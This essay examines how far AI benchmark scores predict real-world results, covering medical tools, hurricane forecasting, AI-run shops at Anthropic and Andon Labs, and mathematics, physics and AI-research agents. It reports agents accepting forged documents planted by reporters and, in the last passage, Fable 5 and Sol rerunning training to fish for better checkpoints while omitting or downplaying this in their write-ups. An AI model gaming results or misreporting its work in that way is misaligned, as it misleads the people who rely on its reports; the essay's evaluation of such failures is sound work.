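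These answers are opinions, and most of the three years came before coding agents were common. By July 2026, firms were increasingly mentioning AI when they discussed productivity with investors, according to the St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity* (2026). These mentions may be weak evidence of productivity gains, since Fortune's *90% of executives say AI hasn't boosted productivity* (2026) reports no measurable link between managers' optimism about AI and their firms' productivity.

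National productivity statistics don't rely on opinions, but they are too noisy to detect effects of the size that executives expect. Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) reports that US output per hour grew at an annual rate of 3.6% that quarter. Forecasters had expected 2.8%, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *U.S. Nonfarm Productivity Jumped 3.6%, Well Above Forecasts* (2026). A single quarter can be misleading, so this is weak evidence that AI raised productivity. Growth over the year to that quarter was 2.1%, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, about the same as the 2.2% average that the bureau had reported in March for the current business cycle.

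The bureau also revises its figures. In early September, Newsroom America reported second-quarter growth of 1.4%, but by November the figure was 2.1%. That 0.7-point revision is larger than the gain executives expect from AI, which works out to just under half a point a year. An effect of that size could last for years before economists could distinguish it from noise, and they would still have to separate it from other causes of growth.

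Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, conclude that AI's effect on national productivity appears small so far. They think the recent pickup in growth probably has causes that predate generative AI, and note that most firms use AI lightly or not at all. The national figures rule out an economy-wide jump as large as the rise in developers' commits. But those figures can't show whether higher benchmark scores lead to higher output, because the whole country gets each new model at about the same time. Records like those of Chen and Stratton's 718 firms are more promising, since some firms switch to a new model months before others.

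## Tools measured the same way before and after deployment

Narrow prediction tools can largely be measured the same way before and after deployment. Forecasters can measure how far a hurricane model's predicted track was from the storm's actual path, both for past storms and for new ones. Doctors can count how many cases of a disease a tool finds in archived records, then count again once a clinic is using it. Studies of programmers instead compare a benchmark score with a different quantity, such as merged pull requests, which makes it hard to tell how much of the score carried over.

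### Epic's sepsis alert

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages organs, and early treatment can save lives. Epic Systems, which sells patient-record software, released a model in 2018 that gives each hospital patient a sepsis risk score from 0 to 100 and updates it every 15 minutes. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

Researchers often judge such scores by the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the disease has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect tool gives 1. Epic reported an interval of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis model from three sites, according to *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of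 Michigan tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays and found an AUROC of 0.63. Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that the alerts missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis and were often false alarms. The meta-analysis found a similar average AUROC, 0.65, across outside studies.

Part of the gap arose because Epic and the Michigan team defined sepsis differently. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, a member of the team accepts Epic's analysis but objects that it defined sepsis by billing codes, which are imprecise about who had sepsis and when. The model also used antibiotic orders as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so the model could score well by flagging patients whose doctors had already noticed signs of one.

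Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. Epic trained it on a clinical definition of sepsis, and hospitals can tune it using data from their own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tracked the new version across 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems, while the first version kept running silently in the background.

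| AUROC | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Epic's own tests | 0.76 to 0.83 | 0.83 to 0.86 |
| The four health systems | 0.65 to 0.84 | 0.82 to 0.92 |

Epic's figures for version 2 predicted its live performance fairly well. Version 2 also beat version 1 at all four systems, so Epic's tests had ranked the two correctly even though they overstated version 1's performance.

Most of the new version's alerts are still false alarms, because sepsis is uncommon. The share of alerts that are correct depends on how common the disease is (prevalence), the share of sick patients the tool flags (sensitivity) and the share of healthy ones it leaves alone (specificity):

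share correct = sensitivity × prevalence / [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

At Michigan, 4.1% of the patients studied had sepsis. With the alert set to catch 60% of cases, its specificity was 83%, and only 13% of flagged patients had sepsis. With the same sensitivity and specificity, about 78% of flagged patients would have sepsis in a test set where half the patients had it. Hospitals also can't safely copy each other's settings, since catching 60% of cases took a threshold score of 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta.

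Even the 60% overstates the share of sepsis cases the alert would catch. Version 2 can't give a reliable score in a patient's first hour without a blood count, so Wong and colleagues left out patients who developed sepsis before then. At Michigan, these patients made up 30.1% of sepsis cases, so the alert would catch about 42% of all cases (0.60 × 0.70), although nobody could have had much warning of the excluded ones.

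By August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using version 2, but more than 100 still used version 1. The four-system study was not designed to test whether the new alerts save lives.

### Retinal screening in Thailand

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina that can blind people with diabetes if doctors find it too late. Thailand has about 4.5 million people with diabetes and 200 retinal specialists, and patients could wait up to ten weeks for someone to read a photograph of their eye. Google built a tool that could in principle read the photograph in ten minutes.

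Raumviboonsuk, Krause and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Learning vs. Human Graders for Classifying Severity Levels of Diabetic Retinopathy*, tested the tool on archived photographs from Thailand's national screening programme. The tool found 97% of cases of moderate or worse retinopathy, compared with 74% for the programme's graders. But the team had excluded 4,595 of the 29,943 photographs, about 15%, because the tool or the human grader could not read them. Clinics still have to do something about patients whose photographs are unreadable.

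Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, observed and interviewed nurses at 11 Thai clinics that used the tool. The nurses screened dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and the tool rejected more than a fifth of the images, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020). Patients with rejected images had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, even when the nurse saw no sign of disease. The tool also needed to upload each image, and one nurse described a morning when a slow connection limited them to ten patients in two hours.

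The tool's diagnoses held up much better than the clinics' routines. The observers worked alongside a study of accuracy, which Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues (2022) published as *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*. Brant, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India*, later checked a random sample of patients from regular service at Aravind Eye Hospitals. All three studies give figures for disease serious enough to threaten sight:

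| | Archived photographs, Thailand | Live clinics, Thailand | Regular service, India |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 7,517 | 7,651 | 4,537 |
| Sensitivity | 92.7% | 91.4% | 95.9% |
| Specificity | 97.6% | 95.4% | 94.9% |

The tool's advantage over people was smaller after deployment, but its accuracy was about the same and it was being compared with better-trained people. On archived photographs, its sensitivity was 32 points higher than that of the regional graders, some of whom were nurses or technicians. In the live clinics, it was less than 7 points higher than that of retina specialists.

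The team behind Google's diabetic retinopathy screening tool changed the procedure in Thailand so that eye specialists reviewed rejected images before anyone told the patient to travel (Beede, 2020, *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*). The tool has since screened more than 600,000 people in India, and a partner company plans to offer it to about a million people in Thailand over ten years (The Nation Thailand, 2025, *Google, Perceptra offer AI-powered diabetic retinopathy screening*).

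Unreadable images are still a problem. In the Indian sample, the tool rejected 20.9% of photographs, while human graders considered 13.1% unreadable. For patients over 60, it rejected about a third. Google set the tool to reject doubtful photographs, which protects its accuracy on those it accepts but sends more people to specialists. Brant and colleagues, several of whom work for Google, kept only images on which three graders agreed, which probably removed some of the hardest cases.

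### Breast screening in Sweden

Developers of AI for mammograms can test it on archived images from women whose later diagnoses are known. This shows how often the software marks a tumour, but not whether a radiologist would act on the mark or would read the images less carefully because the software had already analysed them.

A Swedish randomised trial called MASAI tested the software as part of national screening, with 105,934 women aged 40 to 74. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram. In the AI group, the software scored each woman's risk from 1 to 10, and only those who scored 10 got a second reading, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

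ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026) reports that in the first results, which came from the screening visits themselves, radiologists had 44% less reading to do and found 29% more cancers. Finding more cancers is not always good, because some might never have caused harm. A stricter check is the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds or within two years of a woman's last one. Screening either missed these cancers or took place before they were visible. Their number would not fall if AI merely found more harmless tumours.

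Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026) and their colleagues published the trial's final results in *The Lancet* in January. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it. HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) reports the trial's formal conclusion that AI-supported screening was "noninferior", meaning that it was not worse by more than a margin set in advance.

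Several headlines credited AI with a 12% reduction in interval cancers. There were about 82 cases in the AI group and 93 in the comparison group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A rough 95% confidence interval runs from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. The larger reductions reported for particular types, such as 27% for some of the more aggressive tumours, are based on even fewer cases.

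The evidence that screening became more accurate is stronger. Specificity was 98.5% in both groups, so screening with AI found the extra cancers without raising the rate of false alarms. Sensitivity, the share of all these cancers that screening caught, was 73.8% with two radiologists, and the detection and interval-cancer figures imply about 80% with AI. Epocrates, a reference service for doctors, gives a p-value of 0.031 for the difference. Doing at least as well with far fewer readings is a considerable success when radiologists are scarce, although the trial has not shown that fewer women die.

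### Hurricane forecasts

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, has a model that forecasts the path and strength of hurricanes. In its own evaluation, Google DeepMind (2026) found that the model's three-day forecasts were on average as good as earlier models' two-day ones.

The model's live record is at least as good. Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026) reports that it predicted storms' paths better than any other leading model in the 2025 Atlantic season, with the official forecast from the US National Hurricane Center second. It led again in 2026, and up to 6 September its path errors across the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific were as much as 30% smaller than the center's for forecasts five days ahead. James Franklin, a former branch chief at the center, compiled the 2026 figures for Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues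 to blow away the competition* (2026).

If errors grow in proportion to how far ahead the forecast looks, the one-day advantage the developer claimed means an error roughly 20% smaller at five days. The live margin was up to 30%, even though the comparison was harder, because the center's forecasters see many models, including DeepMind's, before they issue their own forecast. The 30% is the model's best result and covers only part of a season, but a lead in two successive seasons is unlikely to be luck.

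Models that predicted storms' paths well did not always predict their strength well. In 2026, DeepMind's model was only as accurate as the official forecasts of strength, and a method that blends several models and corrects their biases was more accurate than both. The European weather centre's AI model predicted paths well in 2025, but its strength forecasts were less accurate than forecasts based on historical averages would have been. In August 2026, its developers introduced a correction that cut the error to a third of its previous size in tests on 2025 storms. The correction's performance on new storms will be a small but useful test of how well such results carry over to deployment.

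Average error also doesn't measure how much a forecast changes from one run to the next. When Hurricane Lowell approached Hawaii in September 2026, DeepMind's model had the smallest average path error, but its forecasts jumped back and forth between runs. The official forecast moved steadily east, and Franklin thought it had settled on the right path sooner. The center accepts slightly larger errors to keep its forecasts steady, because officials can't keep ordering and cancelling evacuations.

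### Why some results carried over

One difference that may explain these results is how closely the test data resembled the field. Epic first tested its alert against billing codes, and Google's team tested on photographs that both the tool and a person could read. MASAI had no such gap because it took place inside the screening programme that would use the software. Epic's second version supports this explanation, since its test results carried over to deployment after Epic changed the definition of sepsis and hospitals tuned the model to their own patients. But Epic also switched to a different kind of model, so we can't tell how much each change contributed.

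How quickly and objectively people learn the true outcome also matters. Anyone can check a hurricane's position five days after a forecast, and the forecast can't change it. A sepsis alert, however, can change both the outcome and the record of it. Wong and colleagues identified sepsis partly from orders for antibiotics and laboratory cultures, so an alert can look correct because it prompted a doctor to place those orders. Conversely, an alert that leads to early treatment may prevent organ damage and then look like a false alarm. The performance of Epic's model for predicting which patients will return to hospital, a much plainer outcome, dropped less in outside studies. Its AUROC averaged 0.70, compared with the 0.73 Epic had reported.

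Finally, an accurate tool helps only if staff can act on its output. Swedish radiologists had to read every mammogram anyway, and hurricane forecasters already compared models as part of their job. But nurses in Thailand had to take better photographs, wait for uploads and arrange referrals. Version 2 of the sepsis alert would give staff 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that began within the next 12 hours, unless the hospital silenced repeats. Four tools are too few to tell which of these differences matters most, particularly because the two that succeeded had all three advantages.

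### How far this applies to general-purpose models

General-purpose models usually lack these advantages. A hurricane model receives the same kind of weather data in testing and in use, but people bring a chatbot all kinds of problems, described in their own words. The models in the Oxford medical trial lost most of their accuracy at this step. Often nobody records whether the chatbot's answer was right. A high score on a broad benchmark is therefore much weaker evidence of real-world performance than a narrow tool's good result on data from the place that will use it.

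The same method can still work when an organisation gives a general-purpose model one fixed task and later records the outcome. An insurer could have a model predict which claims are fraudulent, hide the predictions from staff for a few months, and compare them with what investigators find. Running two models on the same claims would show whether the one with the higher benchmark score was better at this task, and by how much. The insurer would need to repeat the check whenever it changed models. Brant and colleagues warn that even an update meant to improve a medical tool can make it worse. Developers replace general-purpose models far more often than hospitals replace retinal software.

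## Trials of agents left to run real businesses and office tasks

Shopkeeping allows a more direct comparison between test and deployment than most other work that general-purpose agents do, because profit means the same thing in a simulated shop as in a real one. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, has run both kinds of shop since 2025.

### A simulated vending machine

In *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), an agent runs a simulated vending machine. The agent starts with $500 and pays a $2 daily fee. It finds suppliers on the web, orders stock by email, sets prices and tells a second agent when to refill the machine. A language model writes the suppliers' replies, using information about what real wholesalers sell.

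A formula simulates customers' purchases. For each product, a model estimates a normal price, daily sales at that price, and how steeply sales fall when the price rises. The program adjusts sales for the weekday, season, weather and choice of products, then adds random noise. A run lasts up to 2,000 messages, and the score is the agent's net worth at the end, counting its cash, the money still in the machine, and the unsold stock at wholesale prices.

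Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest average over five runs, $2,218, followed by o3-mini with $907. The one person who tried the task finished with $844. But Sonnet ended above its starting $500 in only three runs, which must have averaged about $3,400, while o3-mini did so in four. Someone opening a single shop might therefore have preferred o3-mini, although a difference of one run in five could easily be due to chance.

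Some runs failed after a small mistake. In one, Sonnet tried to stock products that had not arrived yet. It then wrongly concluded that the business had failed, announced its closure, and tried to report the $2 daily fee to the FBI. Agents rarely recovered after errors compounded like this.

A later version covers a full simulated year and scores only the final cash balance. It adds dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. Newer models do not always score higher. In the conference talk *Vending-Bench*, Petersson (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 and Fable both did worse than the older Opus 4.7. Petersson attributes Opus 4.8's result to Anthropic dropping a part of the model's training meant to teach business skills.

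### Claude's shop at Anthropic

In spring 2025, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes the shop as a small fridge with some baskets and an iPad for payment. Employees sent requests to the agent, nicknamed Claudius, over Slack. Andon Labs restocked the shelves and secretly acted as the wholesaler.

The shop lost money. Claudius was good at finding suppliers for unusual products, and it refused requests for harmful ones. But it gave discount codes to people who pressed for them and gave some items away. Its largest loss came from selling metal cubes for less than it had paid for them. It also failed to accept an offer of $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that sells online for $15, and for a while it told customers to pay into an account that did not exist.

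Claudius did not reliably learn from these mistakes. When an employee pointed out that nearly all its customers qualified for its 25% staff discount, it announced a plan to end discount codes, then brought them back within days. At the end of March, it also began claiming that it was a person and would deliver orders wearing a blue blazer.

An older Claude model had more than quadrupled its money on average in Vending-Bench, which suggested a much better result. The benchmark could not have predicted the discounts, because its customers never speak and either buy at the posted price or don't buy. Latent Space's *Reality*, an interview with Backlund and Petersson, describes real humans as "out of distribution" for simulated agents, meaning that humans behave in ways the simulation does not cover.

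The simulation did give some warning of other failures. Its agents were wrong about what they had in stock and acted on events that had not happened. Claudius similarly described meetings with people who did not exist. Andon Labs added refund demands and dishonest suppliers to Vending-Bench 2 after it had begun running real machines, so those features don't show that the simulation predicted such problems.

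### Newer models, better tools and a manager

The shop did much better in its second phase. *Project Vend*, Anthropic's December 2025 report on that phase, found that weeks with a negative profit margin had largely disappeared and that the business had expanded to New York and London. The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* also describes the shop as profitable, but it relies on Anthropic's report.

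Anthropic had switched to Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5. It also gave Claudius customer records, a web browser, a way to see what each item had cost, and a way to collect payment before ordering. New instructions made Claudius check prices and delivery times before quoting them, which Anthropic considers one of the most effective changes. Employees had also grown tired of pressing for deals. With so many changes at once, we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the newer models. Running Sonnet 3.7 with the new tools would have helped show this.

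Anthropic also added a second agent, Seymour Cash, as chief executive. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Seymour approved requests to treat customers leniently about eight times as often as it refused them. Anthropic suspects the shop may have become profitable despite Seymour, which ran on the same model as Claudius and shared many of its weaknesses.

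People still had to step in. An engineer proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, and both agents were ready to agree until another employee told them that US law bans such contracts. Claudius also offered someone $10 an hour to guard the fridge, well below California's minimum wage. It could pay for stock only through a person, and people delivered the goods and stacked the shelves. The profits are therefore evidence only about agents with human help.

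Anthropic then let reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* try to break both versions. According to a passage from the newspaper quoted on Hacker News, the two agents accepted a forged document as real, concluded that the company's board had suspended all for-profit sales, and made everything free. Reporters trying to cheat a shop are a much harder test than ordinary customers, but any shop open to the public will get a few customers who try the same thing.

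### A store and a café

In April 2026, Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a San Francisco store run by a Claude-based agent called Luna. Accounting Today's *An AI agent takes over a store and orders too many candles* reports a budget of $100,000, rent of $7,500 a month and early losses of about $13,000. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) reports that only $60,000 was left by September and quotes a reporter who found no other customers and little worth buying.

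Five months' rent is $37,500. If Luna's budget covers the rent, the rent explains nearly all of the fall, and a human manager would have owed the same amount. The sales are a clearer sign of trouble, since the reporter found they were far below the cost of running the AI.

Luna also does less managing than its job title suggests. A clerk told *IEEE Spectrum*, in a passage that Slashdot quotes, that it was "almost like I'm running the store" alongside an AI with a checklist, although he also called Luna a decent manager. In August, Luna recommended dismissing a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had lost track of the policy it had written, according to Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*. Humans reviewed the recommendation and carried out the dismissal, according to Pandey (2026), in *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco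 Store*.

Andon Labs' café in Stockholm has also lost money. In *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, Willison (2026) relays that the café's agent ordered 120 eggs, although the café had no stove, and 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. The café lost 6,000 over a few months under Gemini 3.1 Pro, according to Petersson, who did not give the currency. Gemini once gave a customer a 99% discount. Andon Labs later replaced it with GPT-5.5.

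GPT-5.5 seemed to do better than Gemini and was harder to talk into giving things away. But the comparison is not fair, because Gemini had run the café during its opening, when newspaper coverage brought unusual demand. GPT-5.5 also made a different kind of mistake when Andon Labs asked it to justify the opening hours. It answered that they were the best possible because the café had no sales at other times, although the café had been closed then.

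A vending machine benchmark is a poor match for either business because it doesn't involve managing staff or cooking food. Other simulations are somewhat closer. *AutoVend* (2026), a benchmark of vending operations, lists RetailBench, which covers a supermarket, and four benchmarks of online shops. It notes that these benchmarks mostly judge an agent by its financial result, which reveals little about why the agent succeeded or failed. Luna can order stock, set reasonable prices and find staff, but Backlund suggests in *When an AI Agent Opens a New Store* that turning a profit may need "something more strategic". If so, an agent could pass a test of each task and still fail to run a shop profitably.

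### Agents working for other companies

Before a conference in June 2026, about 25 journalists at *Fortune* tested Vendo, an Andon Labs agent assigned to buy supplies for attendees. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* that Vendo refused requests for firearms and marijuana. It also rejected a forged letter on hotel notepaper, the kind of trick that had worked on the *Journal*'s machine. One rejected forgery is too little evidence to show that newer agents can reliably spot them.

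Vendo had more trouble with the volume of work. Faced with dozens of requests at once, it lost track of several orders and recorded items as bought when they weren't. It then ordered everything the night before the conference, and the supplies only just arrived in time. An agent in Vending-Bench had similarly lost track of which orders had arrived. ShellBench's errands are closer to Vendo's job, but agents attempt each one separately, so a good score would not rule out this problem.

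Starbucks dropped an AI system for counting stock after nine months. The system miscounted inventory and slowed baristas down, according to *Starbucks quietly retired its AI agent just months after deployment* (Rogelberg, 2026). A test that measured only the share of correct counts would miss any time baristas spent recounting.

### Why 99% reliability may not be enough

Running a shop takes thousands of steps, so small differences in reliability can matter a great deal. Suppose an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, the steps are independent, and one mistake ruins the job. Its chance of finishing a job of 100 steps is:

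0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

If the agent got 99.9% of steps right, its chance of finishing the job would be about 90%. The two agents would score less than a percentage point apart on a benchmark of single steps, but one would finish more than twice as many long jobs as the other.

The steps in real work depend on each other, partly because agents and people check for mistakes and correct them. If checks catch and fix nine errors in ten, the agent that gets 99% of steps right leaves an error uncorrected in only 0.1% of steps and finishes about 90% of jobs. But a checker that tends to make the same mistakes as the agent will catch far fewer errors, and if it catches only one in ten, the agent finishes just 40% of jobs. This may be why Seymour helped so little, while looking up an item's cost before quoting a price helped a lot, since the supplier's price doesn't depend on what the model assumes.

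Mistakes also lead to more mistakes, as in the run that ended with the FBI. Suppose 1% of steps still go wrong, but the errors come in bursts of ten. A new burst then starts about once every 1,000 steps, so about 90% of 100-step jobs contain no errors, while the rest go badly wrong. An agent with a 99% success rate per step could therefore finish 37% of these jobs if its errors are independent, or 90% if they come in bursts.

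A shop's profit may also depend more on its agent's few worst decisions than on how often the agent is right. A shop can survive many mistakes that each lose a few dollars, such as selling a metal cube too cheaply, but an agent that believes a forged letter from the board can lose the entire stock.

### What a single shop can tell us

Each of these trials followed one business, often with unusual customers. By August 2025, Andon Labs had installed seven real vending machines, all in the offices of AI companies and related firms, according to its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025). Employees there may be more interested than most customers in tricking an agent, or more forgiving when it fails.

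The companies involved also benefit from the attention. Anthropic sells Claude, and in September 2026 Andon Labs began offering outsiders the platform that runs its businesses. Odd failures, such as an agent ordering 120 eggs for a café with no stove, make better stories than routine restocking, but claims of success need just as much caution. Petersson told *Fortune* that humans probably couldn't run the vending machines much better, but cited no comparison with machines run by people. Lichtenberg describes the original experiment as having "no human input", whereas Anthropic reports that its agents needed a great deal of human support.

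Andon Labs partly addresses the problem of relying on single cases by copying a real business's records and message history at a chosen moment, then having different models continue from there in a simulation. It used this method after Gemini, running a radio station, agreed to play a song associated with Nazi marches, giving each model the same request 25 times. Grok 4.3 played the song in over 90% of trials and Gemini 3.5 Flash in about half, while Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 never did. With only 25 trials, a result of zero is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 11%.

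The same method could show how often each model would grant the café customer's 99% discount. It would be less accurate at predicting a year's profit, because every customer after the copied moment is simulated.

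## Results in scientific research

A valid proof of a test problem would be just as valid in a journal, whereas customers in a simulated shop may behave differently from real ones. Scientific fields differ in how closely a test can resemble the real work, and this table lists the fields with the closest resemblance first.

| Field | What a typical test asks for | What research also needs | How people check a result |
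|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | A proof | A problem worth solving | A computer can check a formal proof |
| Theoretical physics | A number or formula | A way to turn a question about nature into a calculation | A second calculation |
| AI research | A higher score on a fixed measure | A new idea and a fair way to test it | Repeated training runs and expert judgement |
| Laboratory biology | A written answer | Hands-on skill | Experiments that take days or weeks |

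### From contest problems to open problems

In July 2024, two Google systems reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, although they took up to three days on a problem. A year later, OpenAI announced a gold-medal result for a model that wrote its proofs in ordinary language. People familiar with the contest questioned the claim because OpenAI had graded the proofs itself, according to *OpenAI jumps gun on International Math Olympiad gold medal announcement*.

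First Proof, a test from February 2026, came closer to research. Eleven mathematicians took ten problems from their own unpublished work and gave AI systems a week to solve them. An unreleased OpenAI model probably solved at least five, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Just Solved 5 of 10 ‘Impossible’ Math Problems*. OpenAI had at first claimed six. According to OpenAI's *First Proof submissions*, the model worked with limited supervision, although staff sometimes suggested that it retry an approach.

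The mathematicians who set those problems already knew the answers. Later in 2026, AI models began to solve problems that nobody had solved. An OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 80-year-old conjecture about how many pairs of points in a set can be the same distance apart, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem*. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, published that summer, presents solutions that took about $2,000 of computation to find. In September, another unreleased model proved that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can develop a singularity, a point where they break down. This settled one of the Millennium Prize problems, which carry $1 million each.

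A list of solved problems doesn't show how often a model succeeds. Willison (2026) noted that OpenAI had not disclosed how many problems it tried and failed to solve before publishing its ten advances.

OpenAI's next large release makes it possible to estimate a success rate. On 6 October, the company posted 722 manuscripts with solutions or progress on 372 problems, and it withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The model had worked on about 4,000 problems, mostly from a single prompt each, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026). It therefore solved or made progress on about 9% of them, and the share it solved completely must be lower because the 372 include partial results.

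The newer model wasn't necessarily worse than an earlier OpenAI model that had solved about half of the First Proof problems. Every First Proof problem had a proof its author had already found, while some of the 4,000 open problems may be far beyond any known method. OpenAI's staff also gave the earlier model more help. Models that did well on research-level tests went on to produce new mathematics, but the test success rate poorly predicted the success rate on open problems. The release covers only one model, so it can't show whether a model with a higher test score would have solved more of the 4,000.

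### What a proof checker does

A 9% success rate would be a serious problem if people had to find the correct answers by hand. Suppose the model had claimed to solve all 4,000 problems and had been right about 372. Referees who accepted every correct proof and caught 90% of the wrong ones would accept 372 correct proofs and about 363 wrong ones, so nearly half of the accepted proofs would be wrong.

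Lean, a programming language for mathematics, largely removes this problem. The model writes its argument in Lean, and a small program accepts it only if every step follows from the axioms or from results the program has already checked. A failed attempt uses computing time but very little of a mathematician's time. About 45% of the October papers came with proof code that a computer can check, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026).

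A proof checker applies the same standard to a test problem and an open problem. If a Lean proof of a conjecture is complete, the conjecture is true, though mathematicians may also want the proof to be clear and interesting. By contrast, software maintainers reject many patches that pass SWE-bench's tests.

People still have to confirm that the statement in Lean means the same as the original conjecture. A slightly wrong definition can turn a hard problem into an easy one, and the program would still accept the proof. The program also cannot determine who deserves credit. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes announcement led to questions about unpublished research by outside mathematicians.

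### Calculations in theoretical physics

Most work in physics has no equivalent of Lean, but physicists can check many calculations by comparing the final numbers. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 unpublished problems collected from specialists in areas ranging from fluid flow to gravity. A world expert could solve a typical problem in about a day or less, while experts in neighbouring fields would need much longer.

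Many of the problems adapt a calculation from a recent paper. One requires the four-dimensional equivalent of a result about black holes in five dimensions. The solver has to find the paper, change the equations, and write a program that solves them without failing at the difficult end points. One of the original paper's authors took about a day to do this.

Chandra and colleagues ran five agents once on every problem, with and without web search.

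| Agent | Correct with web search | Correct without | Cost with web search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | 46 | $116 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | 46 | $240 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 31 | $95 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 | 25 | $37 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 26 | $312 |

Astra scored 98%, with a 95% interval from about 89% to nearly 100%. With web search, Astra solved three problems that Opus missed, and Opus solved none that Astra missed. If the two agents were equally good, a split that one-sided would happen by chance a quarter of the time. The gap between these two and the other three agents is much too large to be due to chance. In the black hole problem, Gemini and GLM used the five-dimensional formulas without adapting them.

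Astra's score was several problems lower at first. When the researchers checked the answers they had marked wrong, they found subtle errors in the experts' solutions, and Astra's answers matched the corrected versions. With the original answer key, even a perfect agent would have lost those marks, as with the broken tasks in SWE-bench Verified.

Searching the web made little difference to most agents' scores. The researchers conclude that the models have memorised much of the physics literature, including formulas that a human would have to look up. The numerical answers were not public, but some contributors had used AI while solving their problems, so the answers may have leaked.

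High scores on this kind of calculation seem to carry over to real ones. In *Yes, Claude can do Nine Loops* (von Hippel, 2026), a former physicist describes challenging AI companies to do a very large calculation in a theory of particle interactions. Researchers knew how to do it in principle, but it seemed to require too much computation. Claude completed it about a month later.

According to Chandra and colleagues, however, agents have not yet made a notable breakthrough of their own in theoretical physics. A famous open problem in mathematics usually comes with a precise statement, so a model can start on it at once. In physics, a calculation comes late in a project, after someone has chosen a theory, asked a good question about it and found a solvable version. The researchers find current agents poor at switching to an easier but equally interesting problem when the original proves too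 hard. When asked for new problems, the agents tend to dwell on details that physicists find dull. These are impressions from the researchers' own work, not measurements.

TheoPhysEval deliberately does not test whether a model can choose a research problem. Its makers wanted answers that were easy to check, and they advised contributors to publish important results instead of submitting them. Astra's score of 98% is therefore good evidence that a physicist can rely on it for a well-defined calculation, but weak evidence of how it would perform on a whole research project.

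### Research on AI itself

AI research is a useful test of whether a quick check is enough, because researchers can train a small model and score it within hours. Agents have done well when someone else chooses the measure. In one project, they beat a human speed record for training a small language model. Two studies from 2026 instead gave agents a research question and let them decide everything else, including how to measure success.

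*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes Epoch AI's test of whether models could invent a training method as good as SDPO, a recent human-designed method in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had not seen the SDPO paper. Each was given 3,000 hours on specialised processors and a strong existing method to beat, but had no internet access.

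Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading, but it made training much slower. With similar training time, it achieved 15%. Even that gain seems to have come from copying older methods. In Epoch AI's full report (Owen, 2026), Fable 5 achieved only 2% of SDPO's gain, which the summary treats as no improvement.

Fable 5 and Sol both made their results look better by repeating almost identical training runs and keeping the best. If the random variation between runs has a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points above the average even when the method has no effect. Fable 5 wrote while working that the reruns were "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning better saved versions of the model. It mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left them out of its own.

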